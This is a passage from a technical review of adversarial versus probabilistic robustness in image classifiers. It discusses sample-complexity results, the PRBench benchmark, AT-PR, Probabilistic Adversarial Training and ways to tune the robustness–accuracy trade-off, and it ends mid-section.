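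One possible classifier gives C's label to everything within ε of C and to the single point B, and A's label to everything else. Its relaxed error is 20%, the best possible, because a random perturbation of A has zero probability of landing exactly on B. But an attacker can move A to B, so the true adversarial error is 60%. The paper rules out such cases by drawing half the perturbations from the real data near each point instead of uniform noise.

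### Does a weaker requirement need less data?

A learner needs enough examples for its performance on them to be a reliable guide to new data. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension of the class of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For robust learning, the relevant patterns are which examples pass the robustness test and which fail, and there can be far more of these than patterns of ordinary labels.

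Robey and colleagues use this in Proposition 4.2. For any tolerance ρ₀ below 1/2 (at most 0.3 in Robey's later version), they construct a class of classifiers for which the worst-case problem requires more data than the relaxed one. At ρ₀ = 1%, the construction uses eight images that are far apart. Each classifier is wrong only on tiny patches near a subset of these images, and the class includes a classifier for every subset. Under the worst-case test, all 256 patterns of passing and failing are possible, so the dimension is 8. At a tolerance of 1%, the patches are too small to count, so the dimension is 1, the same as for ordinary learning.

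Robey and colleagues say that the relaxed problem can need exponentially fewer examples, but the dimension in the construction grows only with the logarithm of 1/ρ₀. When ρ₀ is 1%, the saving is about eightfold, and when ρ₀ is 10^−194, the dimension is only 646. The proposition also establishes only that some class behaves this way, not that neural networks do.

Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, found classes for which the same relaxation doesn't help. They study proper learning, where the learner must choose a classifier from the given class, as ordinary training does. For uniform perturbations in a ball and any ρ below 1, they construct a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under the quantile test. For any sample size, there is such a class in which some classifier has no errors on the test,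 yet with probability at least 1/7 the learner picks one that fails on more than 1/8 of the data. This result is consistent with Proposition 4.2, which concerns different classes.

The difficulty comes from the test's sharp threshold. At ρ = 1%, a classifier passes on an image if it misclassifies 0.99% of the perturbations but fails if it misclassifies 1.01%, so tiny differences between classifiers can produce any pattern of results. Raman and colleagues prove that losses without such jumps are learnable. If the loss changes by at most L times the change in the margin (the chance that a random perturbation is classified correctly minus the chance that it is misclassified), then minimising the average training loss works for every class of finite VC dimension, and the number of examples needed grows at most about as fast as L².

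One example is p/ρ capped at 1, the CVaR loss for right-or-wrong answers. CVaR is therefore easier to learn than the quantile loss, and it is also easier to compute. For this loss, L is 1/(2ρ), so reducing ρ from 10% to 1% multiplies the number of examples known to be enough by about 100. The guarantee assumes that the learner has the exact value of p and finds the true minimum, which is not the case for a network trained on twenty draws per image.

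A result from September 2026 weakens the case for relaxing worst-case robustness in order to save data. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that worst-case robustness needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, for any perturbation set. Omar Montasser independently proved this slightly earlier for problems that some classifier in the class solves perfectly. The learner must be allowed to combine classifiers into one that may lie outside the original class. The class in Proposition 4.2 has an ordinary VC dimension of 1, so such a learner would also need at most a constant factor more data for the worst case there.

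Hanneke and Shaeiri train robust classifiers on random subsets of the data, keeping each example with probability 1/2, and let the classifiers vote. Suppose some classifier in the class makes no errors under attack. A robust classifier trained on an example is then right on every allowed perturbation of it, so only classifiers not trained on that example can be wrong there. If the vote failed on many left-out examples, many classifiers would have to share the same large set of errors, and their training subsets would all have to exclude those examples, which very few random subsets do. The number of left-out examples on which the vote fails is therefore at most 60 times the VC dimension, however large the sample is.

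The exact method trains a classifier on every possible subset. Sampling subsets reduces the number of classifiers to train, but Montasser showed that for some classes, any learner that uses a robust training routine as a black box must still call it a very large number of times. The theory also assumes that each run finds the classifier with the fewest errors under attack, which PGD training does only approximately. The guarantee is relative to the best robust classifier in the class, which may have poor clean accuracy, so it doesn't settle the dispute over the trade-off.

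## Does adversarial training beat the methods built for random perturbations?

A network that withstands every perturbation in a set also withstands random ones from that set, so adversarial training should also improve average-case robustness. Methods that train on random perturbations are therefore useful only if they do better on random perturbations or lose less clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches in PRBench, posted in November 2025, and concluded that adversarial training generally does better on both random and worst-case perturbations. But much of its lead on random perturbations arises because the scores leave out images that each network misclassifies even without perturbation, and adversarially trained networks misclassify many more of these.

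### What the benchmark compares

PRBench covers 229 trained networks, 13 training methods, ten architectures and seven datasets, from MNIST to a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Six of the methods are kinds of adversarial training. Another four draw perturbations at random. These are CVaR training and noise training with uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise. On every dataset except MNIST, the training radius is 8/255, or about 0.03. Zhang and colleagues tested each network on 100 random perturbations per image, at that radius and at three larger ones up to 0.12.

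TRADES, one of the six kinds of adversarial training, comes from the 2019 paper with the example of alternating strips. Its loss is the cross-entropy on the clean image plus a weight λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's predictions on the clean image and on a perturbed copy. The divergence is zero when the two predictions agree, and the attack looks for the perturbation that makes it largest.

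Suppose the network gives a photograph of a frog probabilities of 70% for "frog" and 30% for "ship", and an attack changes these to 40% and 60%. The clean cross-entropy is 0.357, and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.184. With λ = 6, the value in PRBench, the TRADES loss is 0.357 + 6 × 0.184 = 1.46. PGD training uses only the cross-entropy on the perturbed copy, which is 0.92.

Zhang and colleagues added their own variant, KL-PGD, to test whether the attack or the loss makes the difference. KL-PGD finds perturbations with the TRADES attack but trains on them with plain cross-entropy, as PGD training does.

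The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent. A later part of this section explains AT-PR.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | PR at 0.03 | PR at 0.12 | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 0 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 89.82 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 94.90 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 98.01 |
| TRADES | 83.34 | 48.99 | 99.55 | 94.55 | 98.22 |
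| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 44.77 | 99.63 | 94.72 | 98.14 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 99.68 | 95.46 | 98.24 |

All the adversarially trained networks score higher than the noise-trained one on random perturbations, by the widest margin at the largest radius. Zhang and colleagues therefore write that PR comes "for free" with adversarial training. They add that the reverse is not true, since the noise-trained network has zero accuracy under AutoAttack.

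In this comparison, KL-PGD has 3.7 points more clean accuracy than PGD training and only 1.6 points less accuracy under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that KL divergence works better than cross-entropy for generating training examples. One possible reason, which the benchmark doesn't test, is that the two attacks treat training images the network already misclassifies differently. PGD pushes such an image further from its correct label, while the KL attack pushes it away from whatever the network currently predicts and so may even move it towards the correct label.

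Zhang and colleagues also combine seven measures into one score: clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, two measures of PR, two generalisation gaps and training time. Adversarial training scores better when all seven have equal weight. But its main drawback is lower clean accuracy, which makes up only a seventh of that score, and Zhang and colleagues note that the right weights depend on the application.

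### Which images should count?

PR is computed only on the images a network classifies correctly. This excludes 1,617 of the 10,000 test images for the PGD-trained network, but only 515 for the standard network. An inaccurate network can therefore still have a high PR. For example, a classifier that labels every image "frog" is right on 10% of CIFAR-10, but its PR is 100% at every radius.

Zhang and colleagues defend excluding misclassified images by arguing that a network shouldn't get credit for being "robustly wrong", meaning that it keeps the same wrong answer under noise. But PR counts a perturbed image as a success only if the network gives the true label, so repeating a wrong answer wouldn't raise the score. The results of Robey and colleagues, who included misclassified images, are consistent with this. Their PGD-trained network had a ProbAcc(0.01) of 82.32%, below its clean accuracy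 of 84.38%. If consistently wrong answers had counted as successes, the score would probably have been well above the clean accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Zaitang Li and co-authors for the view that a misclassified image has zero robustness. That view is a reason to count the image as a failure rather than leave it out.

Leaving out the images that the network misclassifies without noise separates the damage done by noise from the network's other errors. But it is misleading when choosing between networks whose clean accuracy differs by ten points, because in use nobody knows in advance which images a network would get right.

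The table shows each PRBench score multiplied by clean accuracy, as in the CVaR comparison. PRBench itself does not report these products. They slightly understate accuracy under noise, because noise occasionally corrects a mistake. The dash marks a score missing from the benchmark's table for Gaussian noise.

| Training | ProbAcc(0.01), all images | PR at 0.03 | PR at 0.08 | PR at 0.10 | PR at 0.12 |
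|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.2 | 92.6 | 72.3 | 58.5 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 89.4 | 93.3 | 85.6 | 77.5 | 66.4 |
| Gaussian noise | – | 92.8 | 89.8 | 86.0 | 79.6 |
| PGD | 82.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| TRADES | 81.9 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 80.3 | 78.8 |
| KL-PGD | 85.9 | 87.2 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 82.9 |
| AT-PR | 84.8 | 86.1 | 84.7 | 83.8 | 82.4 |

At the training radius, the methods rank in nearly the reverse of the published order. Noise training has the highest ProbAcc(0.01). PGD training is three points below standard training on that metric and nine points below it in PR at 0.03.

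Adversarial training catches up as the noise gets stronger, because its accuracy falls very slowly. PGD training overtakes uniform-noise training at a noise level between 0.08 and 0.10, but only matches Gaussian-noise training at 0.12. KL-PGD overtakes Gaussian-noise training between 0.10 and 0.12.

Which method wins depends on the noise used in training and testing, as well as on the denominator and the radius. Under Gaussian test noise at 0.08, the converted PR is 86.1% for Gaussian-noise training and 81.0% for PGD training. At 0.10, PGD training leads by 79.2% to 77.8%, and at 0.12 it leads by eleven percentage points.

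Gaussian noise seems to be stronger than uniform noise at the same nominal radius. At a radius of 0.12, the standard network's published PR is 30.6% under Gaussian noise and 47.07% under uniform noise. Training on Gaussian noise may therefore help mainly because the noise is stronger.

The comparison at large radii has a weakness. Noise training used noise of about 0.03, but the networks were then tested on noise of 0.12, four times as large. Someone who expects noise of 0.12 can train on it, but the benchmark's main comparison includes no network trained that way. At the same radius, adversarial training is also much more demanding than noise training, by a factor of up to 96 in the linear model. So adversarially trained networks have learned to withstand much larger changes, and it is not surprising that this helps at 0.12.

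### Larger networks and the cost in clean accuracy

The benchmark also includes five vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Unlike the ResNet-18, they started from pre-trained weights. On ViT-Base, which has 86 million weights, standard training reached 98.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.38% for PGD training.

Noise damages these larger networks less, so adversarial training has less room to improve them. At 0.12 and over all test images, PR on ViT-Base is 89.3% with Gaussian-noise training, 87.0% with KL-PGD, 86.2% with uniform-noise training and 84.6% with PGD training. On ViT-Large, PR is 86.7% with standard training alone and 85.6% with PGD training. Uniform-noise training beats PGD training at 0.12 on four of the five transformers and is less than half a percentage point behind on the fifth, DeiT-Tiny.

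Average-case robustness therefore requires no further sacrifice only for someone who already needs worst-case robustness and has accepted the loss of clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues cautiously propose a "bold hypothesis", that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at PR. Their results support it where an attacker is a real concern, since random training gave almost no protection and adversarial training also improved PR. But noise training has the better results over all images when the only threat is random noise of a known and moderate size.

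### The gap between training and test images

The table shows the benchmark's generalisation gaps in percentage points. Each gap is the score on training images minus the score on test images. The network is again the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Gap in PR at 0.03 | Gap under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.24 | 0 |
| Uniform noise | 4.83 | 0.04 |
| PGD | 11.40 | 25.02 |
| TRADES | 10.29 | 16.12 |
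| KL-PGD | 7.28 | 14.57 |
| AT-PR | 11.69 | 27.43 |

Noise training has a smaller gap in PR between training and test images than any adversarial method in the table. Its gap under attack is also tiny, but only because its accuracy under attack is near zero on both sets.

The gaps in PR can't have the same denominator as the published PR scores. The standard network's PR is 97.64% on test images, so adding the gap of 6.24 points would give 103.88% on training images. Zhang and colleagues presumably included misclassified images when they calculated the gaps. If so, the standard network's score falls from about 98.9% on training images to 92.6% on test images, and most of that drop could be the usual loss of accuracy on new images.

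Zhang and colleagues explain the gaps with algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained network changes if one training image is replaced. If it hardly changes, the network can't depend much on any single image, so its losses on training and test images should be close. Adversarial training is less stable because a small change in the weights can make a different perturbation the worst one, which makes the gradient jump. Their bound on the gap therefore has an extra term that grows with the perturbation radius and the number of training steps, and doesn't vanish with more training images. The bound for noise training lacks this term because the random draws don't depend on the weights.

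They also argue that PGD training has a larger gap than TRADES because its loss doesn't penalise differences between the clean and perturbed predictions. KL-PGD doesn't fit this explanation, because it also lacks this penalty but both its gaps are smaller than those of TRADES. The choice of attack seems to matter at least as much as the penalty.

### AT-PR: training on the widest failure

Some researchers have tried to adapt adversarial training to random perturbations instead of choosing between the two. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argued that PR needed its own form of adversarial training and that none existed. The proposal was to look for the adversarial example with the widest failing region around it, instead of the one with the highest loss. In symbols, training should minimise the average over images of

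maximum k such that PR(x + δ, k) = 0 for some allowed δ

Here k is the radius of a second neighbourhood, centred on the adversarial example x + δ. A PR of zero means the network misclassifies essentially everything in that neighbourhood.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, turned this idea into a method called AT-PR. One training step works like this:

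1. Run PGD from several random starting points, which gives several candidate adversarial examples. PRBench uses five.
2. Search outwards from each candidate for the decision boundary, to estimate how wide the failing region around it is.
3. Keep the candidate with the widest region and train the network to label it correctly.

Suppose that only one pixel can change, by up to 8 in either direction. The network fails when the change is between 5 and 5.2, where the loss is 9, and between −7 and −3, where the loss is 4. Together these regions cover 26% of the perturbations. PGD with enough restarts would train on the narrow region because its loss is higher, but correcting that region would still leave failures on 25% of perturbations. AT-PR would train on the middle of the wide region, and correcting the wide region would leave failures on about 1%.

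This reasoning doesn't carry over well to thousands of dimensions. With 3,072 pixel values, a neighbourhood with 99% of the radius of the perturbation set has only 0.99^3072 of its volume, or about 4 parts in 100 trillion. The width of the largest failing neighbourhood is therefore a very poor guide to the share of random perturbations that fail. In the linear model, the 1% that fail lie in a thin cap rather than a ball, on the far side of the boundary.

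AT-PR searches for adversarial examples surrounded by wide failing regions. Near a flat boundary, the failing region around an example extends as far as the example lies beyond the boundary, so the widest region surrounds the example furthest beyond it. An ordinary attack looks for roughly the same example, which may be why AT-PR behaves so much like standard adversarial training in the benchmark. Compared with PGD training, AT-PR gains 2.5 points of clean accuracy and 0.2 points of ProbAcc(0.01), but loses 2.3 points under AutoAttack. KL-PGD, which doesn't search for wide regions, has higher accuracy than AT-PR both on clean data and under AutoAttack, and almost the same PR.

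Zhang, Chen and colleagues also claim a smaller trade-off in generalisation. The benchmark supports this if they mean clean accuracy, but not if they mean the gap between training and test images, since those gaps are slightly larger for AT-PR than for PGD training.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) did not find the same gain in clean accuracy in a later comparison, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*. They trained two architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and AT-PR had lower clean accuracy than PGD training in all four combinations. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it scored 80.33% against 82.00%. Zhao and Khastgir also co-authored the benchmark and AT-PR, so different settings or chance seem more likely to explain the conflicting results than the teams favoring different methods.

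### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

The newer method, from September 2026, treats adversarial examples as random samples. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir define a probability distribution over images as the product of two others. The "distance" distribution favours images close to the original, and the "victim" distribution favours images on which the network has a high loss:

adversarial probability ∝ exp(−c₁ × squared distance) × exp(c₂ × loss)

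Their idea is that the two distributions overlap where adversarial examples lie, so training should push them apart.

If the random perturbations are drawn from the distance distribution, its product with exp(c₂ × loss) is exactly the distribution that the adversary behind the tilted loss would choose at t = c₂. Training on equally weighted samples from this product therefore follows the gradient of the tilted loss. This would be a way to train for an intermediate level of robustness on CIFAR-10, where plain sampling works badly.

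To draw the samples they use Langevin dynamics, a method that follows a gradient while adding random noise. For each training image:

1. Start from random static.
2. Add a little Gaussian noise to every pixel.
3. Take a gradient step that lowers c₁ × squared distance − c₂ × loss. This pulls the static towards the original image and towards a high loss at the same time.
4. Repeat the last two steps 100 times.
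5. Train the network on the result, with slightly less weight on images that have a high loss.

The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both attacks take 20 steps at a radius of 8/255. The random perturbations have a scale of 0.2, more than six times that radius.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | PR at 0.1 | PR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.75 | 0 | 0 | 49.82 | 16.36 |
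| PGD | 82.00 | 45.80 | 44.94 | 95.26 | 77.03 |
| TRADES | 79.62 | 48.78 | 45.91 | 94.33 | 77.33 |
| AT-PR | 80.33 | 40.58 | 39.23 | 95.25 | 78.22 |
| Probabilistic Adversarial Training | 82.44 | 32.53 | 30.51 | 95.53 | 80.62 |

Compared with PGD training, the new method gains 3.6 points of PR at 0.2 but only 0.3 points at 0.1. It loses 13.3 points of accuracy under PGD attack, while clean accuracy hardly changes. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir attribute the lower accuracy under attack to putting less weight on extreme examples. A user of the new method would give up a good deal of protection against an attacker for a modest gain under very strong noise.

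The PR scores here are far above clean accuracy for every adversarially trained network, so they must leave out misclassified images too. Over all test images, PR at 0.2 is 66.5% for the new method and 63.2% for PGD training. Clean logit pairing, a relative of TRADES that penalises the squared difference between clean and perturbed predictions, comes closest to the new method at 65.6%. The new method also scores highest at 0.2 in the other three combinations of dataset and architecture. At 0.1 on the ResNet-18, clean logit pairing scores 79.4% and the new method 78.8%.

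### Does the theory describe the method?

The paper's first theorem on robustness gives a lower bound on PR in terms of the KL divergence between the two distributions. The proof shows that the divergence and the normalising constants cancel, and what is left is Markov's inequality:

PR ≥ 1 − (average loss under random noise) / (lowest loss at which an error can happen)

In the running example, the loss is 5 on 1% of perturbations and 0.1 on the rest, for an average of 0.149. The bound therefore guarantees a PR of at least 1 − 0.149/0.69, or 78%, while the true value is 99%. The bound is valid, but improving it just means lowering the average loss under random noise, which is what noise training does.

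Their Theorem 5 confirms this for an exact version of the method, which draws many samples for one image from the adversarial distribution and weights each sample by exp(−c₂ × loss). As the number of samples grows, the weighted gradient converges to the gradient of noise training, because the sampler makes high-loss perturbations more likely by a factor of exp(c₂ × loss) and the weights cancel that factor.

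In the same example, with c₂ = 0.42 as in the experiments, the sampler raises the damaging perturbations from 1% of the draws to 7.3%. The weights, 0.12 for each damaging perturbation and 0.96 for each harmless one, then cancel this increase, so the damaging ones again have 1% of the influence. Noise training would reach the same average without the 100 gradient steps, although it would need more draws to include as many of the rare failures.

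Unlike this exact version, the working algorithm draws only one sample per image, so the weights compare different images instead of different perturbations of the same image. It also replaces c₂ in the weights with a much smaller number, β = 0.001. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir explain that weights using c₂ would concentrate training on the easiest images in each batch and nearly ignore the hard ones.

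With β = 0.001, the weights are almost equal. Even a loss of 10 lowers an image's weight by only 1%. According to an analysis in an appendix, this version follows the gradient of a tilted loss with t = c₂ − β = 0.419, with slightly less emphasis on vulnerable images. So the method used in the experiments is, in theory, training on the tilted loss, and the down-weighting of extreme examples has almost no effect.

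The sampler is another problem, because the theory assumes that it draws exactly from the adversarial distribution. With a step size of 0.3, Langevin dynamics requires noise with a standard deviation of √0.6, or about 0.77, but the experiments used 0.001. With so little noise, the procedure is close to an ordinary gradient attack with a distance penalty instead of a fixed radius.

With the published constants, an exact sampler seems undesirable anyway. At c₁ = 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1, turning a black pixel white lowers the image's probability under the distance distribution by only 26%. Random draws from that distribution would look like static, so noise training on them would be useless, and so would the tilted loss built on them. Unless the code scales something differently, the formal results describe a different algorithm from the one it runs.

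The method's results make more sense if it is a penalised attack. A tilt of 0.419 is too mild to expect a network trained with it to withstand a third of PGD attacks. An attack that penalises total squared distance also produces perturbations that differ in shape and size from PGD's, which can change every pixel by up to 8/255. That difference could explain the lower accuracy under PGD and the higher PR at large scales.

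### Could the weighting still matter?

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir tested the weighting by removing it. They report that it is essential, citing a fall in PR at 0.2 from 67.12% to 63.98% on CIFAR-100 with WRN-50-2, a wider network. Their other results are less clear:

| Dataset and network | PR at 0.2 with weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.62 | 79.81 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 82.19 | 79.25 |
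| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.78 | 59.83 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 67.12 | 63.98 |

Changes of about half a per cent in the weights seem unlikely to raise PR by three points on one network and do nothing on another. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the images, can also give different results. The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, so readers can't tell how much of the three-point gain is due to chance.

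Results for the same weighting with other attacks suggest that chance plays a large part. With PGD training, the weighting lowered PR at 0.2 by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 but raised it by 3.2 points on CIFAR-100 with a WRN-50-2, where clean accuracy fell from 49.55% to 44.87%. With FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-50-2, accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 42.63%, a change far too large for nearly equal weights to explain.

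The comparison with PGD training is more convincing than the comparison of weights, because the new method has the higher PR at every scale in all four combinations. Its unweighted version also beats PGD training at 0.2 in three of the four and is 0.7 points lower in the other. Something about the sampled examples probably helps under strong noise. But the comparison doesn't include a network trained on noise, even though Theorem 5 makes noise training the target of the exact method. A network trained on noise at a scale of 0.2 would be the obvious baseline, and training it would take far less compute.

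Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir also report only one value of c₂. In their theory, c₂ determines the tilt and so the level of robustness between the average and the worst case. In the algorithm they ran, raising c₂ would let the attack use larger distances to reach a higher loss. Training a series of networks at different values of c₂ would show whether it controls the level of robustness.

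## Can the level be set by the radius, the loss weights, the noise or a mixture of models?

The 229 networks in *PRBench* fall on two separate trade-off curves, one for adversarial training and one for methods aimed at random perturbations. Zhang and colleagues kept the radius and the loss weights fixed within each method, so the benchmark provides little evidence about what lies between the curves. Other researchers have varied these settings, and some have combined two trained networks instead of training a new one. Most of these approaches produce networks with intermediate clean and adversarial accuracy, but few let a user specify the level in advance.

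Any such control should do better than choosing at random between a standard network and a robust one. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports results for two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The standard network has 95.28% clean accuracy and 0% under AutoAttack, while the robust one has 83.53% and 40.75%. Choosing between them with equal probability for each image gives 89.4% clean accuracy and about 20.4% under attack. Changing the probability gives any other point on the straight line between the two networks' results, with no further training.

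### A smaller radius

Adversarial training with a smaller radius ε uses the same algorithm but clips perturbations more tightly. At ε = 0 it becomes standard training, so intermediate radii fall between standard and full adversarial training. However, the effect of a given radius is hard to predict.

The change can be abrupt, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and 3,072 weak ones. An attacker with radius ε can reduce the average strength of each weak feature from 0.054 to 0.054 − ε. The best classifier for radius ε therefore gives the weak features less influence as ε grows, and ignores them once ε reaches 0.054. The table shows how these classifiers perform on clean data and against an attack of radius 0.108.

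| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 0.108 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.02 | 99.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.04 | 99.3% | 13.0% |
| 0.045 | 97.6% | 45.9% |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.108 | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Nearly all of the change in robustness happens between training radii of 0.04 and 0.05, so training at half the attack radius gives as much robustness as training at the full radius. Classifiers trained at intermediate radii do about as well as choosing at random between the two extreme classifiers. At a clean accuracy of 97.6%, the random choice gives 45.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 45.9% for the classifier trained at 0.045.

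Real images have features of many strengths, so the curve for a real network is probably smoother. But its shape depends on the data, and the only way to find the right training radius is to train several networks at different radii and test them all at the radius that matters.

A single radius also treats all images alike, although some lie much closer to another class than others. Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training (IAAT), by Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), gives each training image its own radius. Bai and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, a larger network than ResNet-18, and measured 89.19% clean accuracy and 53.73% under 20-step PGD. IAAT gives a single point on the trade-off curve, with no explicit setting for moving along it. MMA training, a related method by Ding and colleagues, is designed to enlarge the margin around each correctly classified image.

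The best radius also depends on what the network is for. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) note in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* that adversarial training can help with ordinary image corruptions, but only if the type and size of the perturbations are chosen carefully.

### The weight on the adversarial loss

A user of TRADES can keep the radius fixed and vary λ, the weight on the divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions. Setting λ = 0 gives standard training, and larger values increase robustness but reduce clean accuracy.

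Bai and colleagues compared networks at λ = 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 6. They chose 0.1 and 0.3 to spread the networks' accuracies fairly evenly between those at 0 and 6. Equal steps in accuracy therefore need very unequal steps in λ. Dividing the loss by 1 + λ makes the weights on its clean and adversarial parts add up to one, and the adversarial part then has 0%, 9%, 23% and 86% of the weight. Most of the change in accuracy happens before the adversarial part's share reaches a quarter.

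Each value of λ also needs its own training run, because a network trained with a fixed loss weight and attack strength learns only one trade-off (*Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off*, 2023).

DALE comes closer to letting a user state a target because it limits the clean loss. But a user who wants 90% clean accuracy still has to find the corresponding loss limit. Robey found the same trade-off on ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50.

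### One network with an adjustable weight

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, train a single network that takes the weight as an input. Their loss is (1 − w) times the clean loss plus w times the loss under PGD, where w lies between 0 and 1. A training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of images and draw a value of w for each, from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.
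2. Attack each image with seven steps of PGD, with the network set to that image's w.
3. Compute each image's loss with its own w, and update the network on the average.

The network must behave differently at different values of w. Wang and colleagues convert w into a list of 128 numbers, from which two small networks compute a scale and a shift for every channel (a feature map computed by a layer). The main network multiplies the channel's values by the scale and adds the shift. For example, a channel that detects fine texture might help on clean images but be easy to attack, so its scale could be 1 at w = 0 and 0.2 at w = 1. The main network uses the same weights at every level.

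This wasn't enough because of batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales each channel using its average and variance over many images. In separately trained networks, these statistics changed sharply between w = 0 and w = 0.1 but overlapped for all the values above zero, so a single set couldn't fit both cases. With a single set, the network's accuracy under attack on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, stayed between 61.81% and 62.62% as w went from 0.1 to 1, so changing w had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues fixed this by giving the network two sets of normalisation layers, one for w = 0 and one for all other values.

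With both sets, one SVHN network ranged from 94.43% clean accuracy and 62.16% accuracy under PGD to 97.07% clean and 37.32% under PGD. Its curve was close to that of networks trained separately for each w, and sometimes above it. Values of w not used in training, such as 0.15 and 0.7, worked about as well, so a user can test many levels without retraining the network.

Wang and colleagues found that the extra layers add about 1.7% to the computation for each image, in a version of the method that can also shrink the network. Training still needs a PGD attack for every batch, but one run replaces six. Drawing w from the whole interval instead of six values gave similar results and took 10% more passes through the data.

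The user still can't specify an accuracy, because the input is a loss weight. Someone who wants 50% adversarial accuracy first has to measure how accuracy changes with the weight on held-out images, although this takes no retraining.

The 37.32% is surprisingly high for the most accurate setting, since standard training usually leaves a network with almost no accuracy under PGD. Some robustness may carry over through the shared weights, or PGD may be missing perturbations that a stronger attack would find. Wang and colleagues also tested PGD with 20 steps, FGSM and FGSM with momentum, but these all follow the gradient of the loss too, so they could miss the same perturbations. As with the CVaR-trained network in *PRBench*, only a test with AutoAttack would show how much of this robustness is real.

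### Averaging the weights of two networks

Another way to get a range of levels from little training is to average the weights of two networks, number by number:

new weights = s × weights of network A + (1 − s) × weights of network B

Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks fails because weights in the same position may have different functions. Croce and colleagues therefore start from one robust network and fine-tune copies of it, which means training them briefly for another purpose. The copies stay similar enough that their weights can be averaged. The averaged network is called a model soup, and it takes no more computation per image than one of the copies.

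A robust vision transformer was fine-tuned on clean ImageNet images for between a third of a pass and three passes through the data. Averaging the fine-tuned model with the original gave a smooth trade-off curve between clean and adversarial accuracy. Briefly fine-tuning a standard network for robustness did not work well, so the method requires at least one full adversarial training run.

Most of the experiments mix different kinds of worst-case robustness, for example against attacks that limit the change to each pixel and attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the whole change. Averaging two networks sometimes did better than either one alone. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy under the per-pixel attack came from a mixture of 90% of the network trained against that attack and 10% of a copy fine-tuned against the Euclidean one. On ImageNet, the best value of s, the weight on the original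 network, was above 1, so the best mixture moved away from the fine-tuned copy.

Averaging has limits when the goals differ more. On CIFAR-10, the best soup correctly classified 42.0% of images under each of three types of attack, while a network trained on all three scored 47.2%.

A soup's robustness level can also be chosen for a specific use. Croce and colleagues made soups of four networks, one fine-tuned on clean images and three robust to different attacks, and searched a grid of 460 combinations for the most accurate one on a new kind of image. About 100 labelled examples were enough to choose well. For the two corruptions they show in detail, pixelation and JPEG compression, the best soup had less of the clean network and more of a robust one as the corruption became more severe.

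One soup, chosen for good average performance over eight versions of ImageNet, averaged 59.46% accuracy across them, compared with 55.84% for standard training and 56.09% for adversarial training. It lost almost no accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, with 82.49% compared with 82.64% for standard training, while adversarial training had 76.88%. These tests use sketches, renderings and corrupted photographs, so they don't measure the soup's accuracy against an attacker.

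### Combining the answers of two networks

Two networks that can't be averaged can still vote. Bai and colleagues take the probabilities from a standard network and a robust one and compute

mixed probability = (1 − α) × standard + α × robust

for every label. The networks can have different architectures and training data, and α can be changed at any time.

Suppose an attack on an image of a frog makes the standard network give "ship" a probability of 100%, while the robust network still gives "frog" 70% and "ship" 20%. If the robust network has weight α = 0.6, the mixed score is 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52 for "ship" and 0.42 for "frog", so the attack succeeds. At α = 0.8, the attack fails because "frog" scores 0.56 and "ship" scores 0.36.

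In general, the standard network can add at most 1 − α to the wrong label's lead. The robust network can overcome this if its own lead for the correct label, multiplied by α, is at least as large. The mixture is therefore safe whenever the robust network keeps a lead of at least

(1 − α)/α

under every allowed perturbation. At α = 0.9 the required lead is 11 percentage points, and at α = 0.6 it is 67. Below α = 0.5 no lead is large enough, so nothing can be guaranteed. The experiments agree with this. With the two ResNet-18 networks, accuracy under PGD rose from near zero to more than 30% around α = 0.5, which is about two thirds of the robust network's own accuracy.

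Mixing the two networks' outputs works better than choosing between the networks by coin flip because the robust network is less confident when it is wrong. The table shows the average lead of the top label over the runner-up, in percentage points, for the same two networks.

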